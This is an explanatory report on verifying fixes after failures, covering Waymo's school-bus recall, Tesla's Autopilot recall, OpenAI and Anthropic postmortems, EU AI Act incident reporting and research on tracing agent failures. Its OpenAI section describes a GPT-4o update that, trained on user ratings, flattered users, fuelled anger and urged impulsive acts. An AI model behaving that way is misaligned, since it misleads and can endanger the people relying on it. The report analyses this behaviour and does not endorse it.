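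The district could do this because all 519 of its buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without cameras would probably have had no count, so the number of known violations is a minimum.

### The stated cause and the first fix

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had caused no known problems of this kind until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes misidentified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past to clear the way.

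The November update made staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo didn't say in its filing whether it also corrected the mistaken predictions. Either way, the new priority should make those mistakes less dangerous, much as blocking untested scanner software protected the X-ray tool from unforeseen image changes.

But the stated cause does not account for every violation the district recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore had another cause, or had the same cause but Waymo did not link them to it. Atlanta's schools were counting violations from May 2025, three months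 before the faulty release, and had counted nine by January, according to Education Week (2026).

Waymo also told the district too early that the problem was solved. On 5 November, the first day of an installation that took until 17 November, it wrote that software updates were in place. The district replied that five more violations had occurred since the letter and that the updates were "clearly not working". All five happened by 14 November, so the cars involved may not have had the updates yet. The violation of 1 December, which the district described to Reuters (carried by Republic World, 2025), was better evidence that the updates were not working, because every affected car had them by then.

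### Why a finished repair became a recall

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on the repair on 30 October. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, two weeks after the last car was updated. Between those dates, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had suspended service as the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). American law requires a recall for a safety defect even if the company has already corrected it.

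The Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives no figures. The recall put the stated cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a defined remedy to judge. It changed nothing in the cars, and Waymo had no owners to notify because it owned the whole fleet.

### The request to stop during school hours

The Austin Independent School District (ISD) demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district made the demand in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). One car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of at least 22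 videos that the television station KXAN reviewed.

Waymo declined the district's request. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). The district asked again in January, after more violations.

Waymo has accepted restrictions for other faults. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, and the company limited service in bad weather while it developed a repair. Two months later, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described cars that might drive at speed through freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to NHTSA.

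The difference seems to be that Waymo believed it already had the fix for the buses, though that belief was untested when the district made its request. A safer rule would be to keep a restriction in place until the effectiveness check is complete, since an installed update may have solved only part of the problem.

The construction-zone fault also resembles the bus fault. Waymo says the software was "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. A useful preventive action after the bus recall would have been to look for other situations in which the software might prioritise wrongly.

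### A different failure in January

The NTSB's account of an incident on 12 January shows how a violation can happen without the fault that Waymo's recall addressed. At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students on East Oltorf Street. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

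In this case the car behaved correctly until a remote worker gave it a false answer, so human review overrode a safeguard that was working. The obvious fix would be to prevent a single remote answer from releasing a car that is waiting near a school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it will want to know what the worker could see, how much time the worker had, and why the car needed remote help.

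Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. This matters when comparing Waymo with people, but it does not help establish why the car moved.

Waymo's later work suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. In February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the company was collecting data on different lighting patterns and conditions and adding what it learned to the system, according to *Senators grill Waymo and Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China*.

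Such a test is good for collecting images but can't show that a rare failure has been fixed. If an unrepaired car passes 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, it would get through 100 test encounters without a failure about 90% of the time.

### How many clean weeks are enough

An effectiveness check starts by asking how likely the results would be if the fix had done nothing. Austin's 19 violations in about 12.4 weeks come to 1.5 a week. If violations occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is

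P(none) = e^(−rate × weeks)

If an update did nothing and incidents continued at an average of 1.5 a week, the chance of two weeks without one would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Many people would accept two such weeks as good evidence of some improvement, but that result is poor evidence of a complete fix, because a partial fix could easily produce it too.

| Clean weeks | Chance if the fix does nothing | Chance if it prevents half of violations | Chance if it prevents 80% |
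|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.06% | 5% |

The rule of three gives the same information in an easier form. After a period with no events, the highest rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the length of the period, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Two weeks without a violation show that the rate is below 1.5 a week. Ten weeks show that it is below 0.3 a week, which could still mean about ten violations in a school year. The district would need three school years without a violation to show that the rate is below one per school year.

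Counting encounters is much faster. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses every week. If the old failure rate was 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 encounters without a violation would be enough to show that the rate had fallen, and the fleet might reach that number in a week or two. Waymo's own recordings would also include violations that no bus camera caught. Waymo could therefore check the fix within weeks, provided that it reviewed every encounter and not only those that led to a citation.

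Repeated fixes need a stricter standard. If a company releases ten useless updates one after another and waits two weeks after each, the chance that at least one is followed by two clean weeks is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A company that stops working on a problem after the first two weeks without an incident will often stop at an update that hasn't solved it. Before each release, the company should decide how long to monitor the update, and choose a longer period if earlier fixes have failed.

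### What the Austin numbers show

By 14 January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in its November letter. Every car had by then had the update for 8.3 weeks. At the old rate, there would have been about 12 violations in that time, and the probability of five or fewer would have been only 1.5%. On this calculation, the fix clearly helped.

But Thanksgiving and the winter break closed schools, and so stopped their buses, for about three of those weeks. In the remaining 5.3 weeks, the old rate would have produced eight violations. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer about 19% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

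The same five violations could also have occurred if Waymo had completely repaired the fault it described. If all 12 of the citations it linked to that fault came from Austin, the other seven violations occurred at a rate of 0.56 a week. That rate alone would produce five or more violations in 5.3 weeks about 18% of the time. The count is therefore not enough to determine whether the fix had no effect or fully repaired one of several causes. That could only be determined by investigating whether, in each violation, the car moved because its software determined that it was in the way, because it misread the lights, or because someone told it to go.

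Fleet growth distorts the count in the other direction. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to an October story about reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. If encounters with school buses also grew fivefold, a fix that prevented 80% of violations per encounter would leave the weekly number of violations unchanged.

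In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version each vehicle was running at the time of an incident, and what part remote assistance had played. With those answers, an analyst could compare violation rates before and after every software release.

### The recall query of November 2026

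The public can't make that comparison because NHTSA marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential when it opened the recall query (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA disclosed only that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. It will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, which could lead to a new or wider recall.

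Even if most incidents came after the fix, it did not necessarily fail, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 30 incidents in the ten school weeks before the update was complete and 42 in the 35 school weeks since, 58% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 3 to 1.2. NHTSA may have stronger evidence in the figures it withheld.

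Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March may be more informative. There were about 20 school weeks between the violation on 25 March and early November. If Waymo's cars still met as many stopped buses in Austin and the cameras were still working, the rule of three puts the rate there below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. That would be a large improvement, and it would suggest that later changes were responsible, since violations had continued for four months after the recall remedy. Waymo mentions "significant improvements" but doesn't describe them.

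Citations are an incomplete measure, however. The 22 September event, which Waymo identified as the first caused by the fault, did not lead to one. A better test would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a Waymo car passed the bus, whether or not it received a citation.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 was harder to check because the fix depended on how drivers behaved. The recall covered about two million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers were not paying enough attention. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not prevent this misuse. Tesla's software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

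NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, four months later, because of crashes in cars that had received the update. It listed 20 of these crashes in a letter to Tesla that May. It also objected that one part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. More than a year after opening the query, NHTSA had not published a conclusion.

A count of 20 crashes cannot show whether the update helped without the distance driven on Autopilot, just as the TruDi reports meant little without the number of operations. Crashes are also too rare to show quickly whether a fix works. Lapses of attention are far more common, so Tesla could have compared how often drivers ignored warnings before and after the update and had an answer within weeks. It would still have had to show that fewer lapses meant fewer crashes.

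The opt-in setting also makes Tesla's fix harder to check than Waymo's. When Waymo installs an update, every car has it, but Tesla could install its update on every car and still not know how many drivers were using all of it. Its check would therefore have to record the settings as well as the software version.

### Why low crash rates don't settle the matter

Both companies answer safety concerns with their overall records. When Peña announced the bus recall, he said Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In testimony, he said it has 10 times fewer serious-injury crashes over the same mileage (Shepardson, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*, 2026). Tesla publishes figures showing that cars with Autopilot on crash less often per mile than the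 average American car, but drivers use Autopilot disproportionately on motorways, where crashes are less frequent anyway.

Even if these figures are correct, they average over every kind of driving, and encounters with school buses are a tiny part of it. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year where human drivers would have had 1,000. If the bus fault then injured one child every year, the fleet's advantage would only fall from 10 times to 9.9, even though parents in Austin would consider the fault intolerable.

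The absence of collisions with children at bus stops is weak evidence of safety for a similar reason. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to drivers who illegally passed school buses. That is about two and a half a year, in a country where people drive about 3 trillion miles a year. A robotaxi fleet driving 100 million miles a year could be a thousand times as dangerous around school buses as human drivers and still have a better than 90% chance of causing no such death that year. Only the violations themselves happen often enough to measure.

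Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo also says it is safer than human drivers around school buses. That claim is more relevant, and some of the data needed to check it exist. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations in total between August and early December 2025. Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of that number. Its cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and Waymo has the figures to show whether they did.

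Waymo's overall safety record is relevant to the district's request for a suspension. If passengers had switched to human-driven cars for eight hours a day, and those cars crash more often, more people might have been hurt. Waymo could have made that argument with numbers. It would still have needed to explain why its cars kept passing school buses after the repair, which is what NHTSA is now asking.

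## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025: faults in models that other companies build on

Waymo could count its failures and repair them because it wrote the software, owned the cars and installed every update itself. A company that builds on a rented language model has much less control. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the models. In 2025 both companies made changes without realising that they worsened their models' answers. Both then published postmortems, which are written accounts of a failure, its causes and the changes made in response.

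### A supplier's change as a root cause

A chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system, because its supplier doesn't intend it for any of the uses the AI Act lists. But a hospital may use the model behind it to summarise patients' records, a bank to assess loan applicants, or an employer to sort job applications.

Suppose the Danish recruitment provider had built its tool on a supplier's model, and the supplier released an update that happened to favour unbroken careers. The tool would start to pass fewer women, although the provider had not changed its own code. If the provider's engineers listed only their own changes, they would not find the cause and might blame the mix of applicants. The supplier would probably not notice either, since it has no reason to test how one customer's tool treats men and women. The written agreement that Article 25 requires can oblige the supplier to announce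 its changes, but it cannot oblige the supplier to know which ones will cause problems.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous in a chatbot. If a hospital built an advice service on a model with the same tendency, the service could agree with a patient who wants to stop taking a necessary drug.

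OpenAI traced the fault to the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

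An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. The main signal scores a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average. Two proposed changes would each raise the weight of users' ratings by 10 percentage points.

| Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
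| 20%, before the changes | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30%, with either change alone | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40%, with both changes | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Either change alone would pass a test of which answer the training favours, but the combination would fail. To measure how much each change contributed in April, OpenAI could have retrained the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI reports no such experiment in either of its postmortems, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter postmortem, which it published first, OpenAI says only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

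### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the finished version before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, gave generally good results. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

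The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. This is a shared cause, like the night shift in the X-ray case. The testers' impressions did not depend on the ratings, so they deserved more weight than the small number of testers suggested.

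OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. But none of the tests a release had to pass measured it, and OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

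- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Announcements of even small updates will describe known limitations.

The sycophancy tests are the strongest of these measures because they work even when nobody is thinking about flattery. The rule about testers' judgement is weaker because OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or who can overrule them. Managers facing the same evidence could therefore make the same choice again.

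### Rolling back before the cause is known

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the updated model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Both steps were containment, and neither required OpenAI to know which training change was at fault, which is the main advantage of a rollback. A rollback requires the supplier to have kept the old version working, and it can also go wrong. In a 2026 outage, OpenAI reversed a faulty configuration change and restored its service, but a second disruption followed a separate bug in its deployment system.

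A rollback also cannot undo what people did on the model's advice. OpenAI confirmed that all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT was using the earlier version, a process measure that shows the rollback was carried out. It published no figures on how often the model flattered users before, during and after the update, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rollback reduced the flattery.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

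Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not retrained its models, but the computers running them began to produce errors. In early August 2025 users started complaining about Claude's answers, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate. It found three faults, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
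|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; repair installed from 4 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Servers dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, 26 August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

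The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version able to handle much longer documents. This was rare at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later requests from that user were likely to go there too.

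The corruption fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picking a token. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai characters in the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious errors.

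The dropped-word fault is the most instructive because a repair exposed it. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025, the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

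But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. For example, if the most probable token had a probability of 60% and the next two had 30% and 10%, losing the first would leave the model choosing the second 75% of the time and the third 25%. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

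Anthropic returned to the earlier code and replaced the shortcut with a slightly less efficient exact calculation. The exact calculation can also change the output slightly, and Anthropic advised that a few customers might benefit from adjusting their settings. A deployer should therefore repeat its own tests after a supplier's repair as well as after an update.

### Why the faults were hard to find

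Anthropic runs standard tests on a change and tries it on a small group of users before installing it more widely. It says the tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The test results also varied too much by chance to show a small decline.

Misrouting that affects few requests is hard to detect from an overall test score. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 45% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls to 89.6%. Anthropic would need about 110,000 questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it compared the two groups of servers directly, about 20 questions to each would be enough. Recording which server answered each request would therefore help far more than a longer test.

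The overlap between the three faults also made them harder to find. Each produced different symptoms, on different models and at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change in load balancing, which would have been harmless without the existing routing fault. An investigator looking for one cause of all the complaints would have rejected each fault, because each explained only some of them.

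Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the faulty answers they needed to reproduce. Hospitals and banks would want to keep these limits, so a deployer that reports a fault should supply an invented or anonymised example that produces it.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the servers that customers use, and tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. The continuous testing matters most, because even a large test cannot detect a routing fault unless it passes through the faulty router.

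### The same difficulty in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem, this time about Claude Code. The faults lay in the program around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons before answering, to shorten delays. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April, according to The Decoder.
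- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, as Willison (2026) recounts. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to be briefer. The instruction reduced the quality of its code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

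Anthropic again found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, because each change affected different users at different times. Its staff could not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that many of them were using versions of the program that differed from the public one, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

Anthropic's promises in 2025 covered the servers, so they could not have prevented these faults. But in both years the company appears to have tested something slightly different from what its customers were using. It has now promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, and to release changes gradually.

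Before the postmortem came out, a customer named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 files from her own Claude Code sessions and found that the model had become less likely to study the code before editing it. Other deployers could do the same if they keep such files.

### What a pinned version protects

Suppliers often let API customers pin a model, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of the latest one. Pinning gives the deployer time to test an update before adopting it, but it would have helped in only one of these cases.

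| Case | What the supplier changed | Would pinning the model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model's training | Yes, if the customer had pinned an earlier version |
| Claude, August 2025 | The servers and the software that runs the model | No |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | The program around the model | No, but Anthropic says the API was not affected |

Pinning also has drawbacks. A customer on an old version doesn't receive the supplier's safety improvements, and must eventually move because suppliers retire old models.

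Pinning cannot protect against faults in the servers, so a deployer should also send the model a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals. Suppose a bank sends 200 cases with known answers and the model normally gets 10 wrong. A control chart would set the limit at about 19 errors. At its worst, the routing fault misrouted 16% of requests. If half of those came back wrong, the bank would expect about 24 errors and would probably notice. In the preceding three weeks, when the fault misrouted 0.8% of requests, it would have added less than one error and the test would have missed it. The bank would therefore still depend on its supplier to report smaller faults.

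### What the suppliers told their customers

OpenAI expected the April update to have subtle effects, so it did not announce the update in advance. It admits that its release notes lacked detail. On its forum, a user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* of having no way to know how the model changed from day to day. The two postmortems, which appeared within a week of the rollback, explain the causes well. But they are about ChatGPT, and neither states whether companies using GPT-4o through the API had received the faulty version.

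Suppliers also run status pages, which work best for outages. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) gives the affected model and the times and length of the disruption. OpenAI (2026) gives similar details of a 30-minute disruption on 4 March 2026. Deployers would have noticed these failures anyway because their requests returned errors, but neither they nor the supplier receive an error message when a model returns a fluent but worse answer.

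Anthropic also used its status page for this kind of fault. It had already reported a problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). On 9 September, 35 days after the routing fault began, Anthropic told customers about it in *Model output quality* (2025). The notice listed the models and dates but described the share of affected requests only as "a small percentage". Anthropic published the actual percentages in its postmortem on 17 September.

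The status page had marked the routing fault as resolved on 4 September, but according to the postmortem, Anthropic only began to install the repair that day. Installation finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service, and was still in progress on Amazon's on 17 September. A bank that relied on the status page and reviewed its decisions only up to 4 September could have missed 12 days of possibly affected decisions.

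Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. The corruption and dropped-word faults affected neither service. A customer therefore needed to know where it had bought access to Claude as well as which model it had used.

### Finding the affected decisions

Even with the full postmortem, a bank could not tell which of its decisions to reconsider. Suppose it used Sonnet 4 to recommend whether to approve loans. It processed 1,000 applications on a day in mid-August, when 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, and another 1,000 in the worst hour of 31 August, when 16% were. Suppose also that misrouting a request had a 25% chance of changing the recommendation.

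The bank could rerun all the applications on the repaired model and look for recommendations that change. But language models do not always give the same answer twice. When the bank reruns applications from July, 2% of recommendations change even without a fault.

| Batch | Changes due to the fault | Changes due to chance | Share due to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 31 August | 40 | 17 | 70% |

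The rerun is useful for 31 August because a loan officer can review 57 applications instead of 1,000, and most of those 57 will have gone wrong because of the fault. It is nearly useless for mid-August, when ten of every eleven changes are due to chance. The sticky routing adds another problem, because the bank's own share of misrouted requests could have been far above or below the average.

A list of the misrouted requests would solve most of this. The bank would then rerun 168 applications instead of 2,000, and nearly all the changes it found would be due to the fault. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention giving customers such a list. Suppliers may not keep the necessary records for long, so a deployer should ask in its contract for the list, an example of the faulty output, and when any fault started and ended on each platform.

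The deployer has to keep the rest of the evidence itself. For each request, it needs to record the time, the platform, the model version, the settings, the full input and output, and the supplier's reference number. It also needs to record the final decision and whether staff changed the model's recommendation. It needs the input to repeat the request, and the final decision to tell whether a bad recommendation harmed anyone.

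### When a supplier must report to the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic explained these faults without having to wait for a regulator. However, the AI Act places a separate reporting duty on suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires them to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

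The Act sets no deadlines in days for these reports. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that suppliers can follow to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta declined, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines:

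| First report within | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model |
| 10 days | Death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights |

The supplier must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 sets no such deadline for final reports on high-risk systems.

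The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the supplier's response and anything the supplier thinks the authorities should do. Under the Code, the supplier must eventually add a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The supplier must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. The Commission has published a template for these reports, but act legal points out that it has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last. Suppliers must keep their records for at least five years.

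Suppliers would probably not have had to report the faults of 2025 unless someone could link them to a serious harm. Flattery that contributed to a mental health crisis might qualify, and so might a misrouted request that led a bank to discriminate. But the supplier would rarely learn of such a case unless a deployer or user told it. Its report would go to the AI Office and national authorities, and would not necessarily reach the companies that had built on the model.

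### Incidents that may escape the duty

In July 2026 OpenAI reported a security incident involving its own models to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act's reporting duty covered this incident but might not cover similar ones.

The main difficulty is the definition of a serious incident, which the EU wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when it added rules for models. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, so an attack that damages only computer systems might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds companies or courts, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines.

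The Act also may not apply to a model that the company has never put on the EU market. MLex (2026) describes a related dispute over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the Act treats a test that was meant to be contained but affects outsiders.

Bastians and Herbosch answer both points by reading the Act according to its purpose, which is to keep the AI Office informed of serious risks. That reading is sensible, but companies have an incentive to prefer the narrower one when deciding whether to report. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI did not report another incident, in May 2026. They want the AI Office to clarify the definition and to consider protecting reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. Such protection would matter most for near misses, which outsiders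 are unlikely to discover.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

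In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. None of the questions reported so far concerns what the two companies tell the businesses that build on their models.

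## Experiments on finding causes from agent logs and incident reports

Anthropic could search its own servers for the faults of August 2025, but an investigator at a hospital or a regulator often has only records, such as a log of what the system did or a news report of the harm. Researchers have tested how often models can find the cause from logs. For faults in ordinary software, the best models of 2026 name the faulty component in nearly nine in ten test cases. For AI agents, the best methods find the step that caused a failure that occurred naturally in half of short logs and about a third of long ones. An agent may take dozens of steps, so an early error can surface much later.

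### One failure, three steps

In an invented example, a hospital's agent drafts an order for a blood thinner at 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the patient's record |
| 2 | It reads the weight, 154 pounds, as 154 kilograms |
| 3 | It calculates a dose of 231 mg instead of 105 mg |
| 4 | It sends the dose to a checking tool, which times out, and continues without a result |
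| 5 | It files the order, and a pharmacist rejects it |

The first error occurs at step 2 and the failure becomes visible at step 5, but the best place for a fix is step 4. Suppose the hospital finds 90 wrong doses in a year of logs, and 30 came from misread units and the rest from misplaced decimal points and wrong formulas. Better handling of units would prevent at most 30. If the program filed only orders that the tool approved, and the tool caught nine errors in ten, this check would stop 81.

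### The "Who and When" experiment

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, which produced 126 of the logs, each with at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the dosing log, that is step 2. The experts marked the labels they doubted, discussed those until all three agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. The final labels are therefore judgements about what a correction would have done.

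The researchers then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the same agent and step by three procedures:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names both.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first that it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

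The table gives the results when the model did not know the correct answer to the agents' task, which an investigator usually does not know either.

| Procedure | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
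| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

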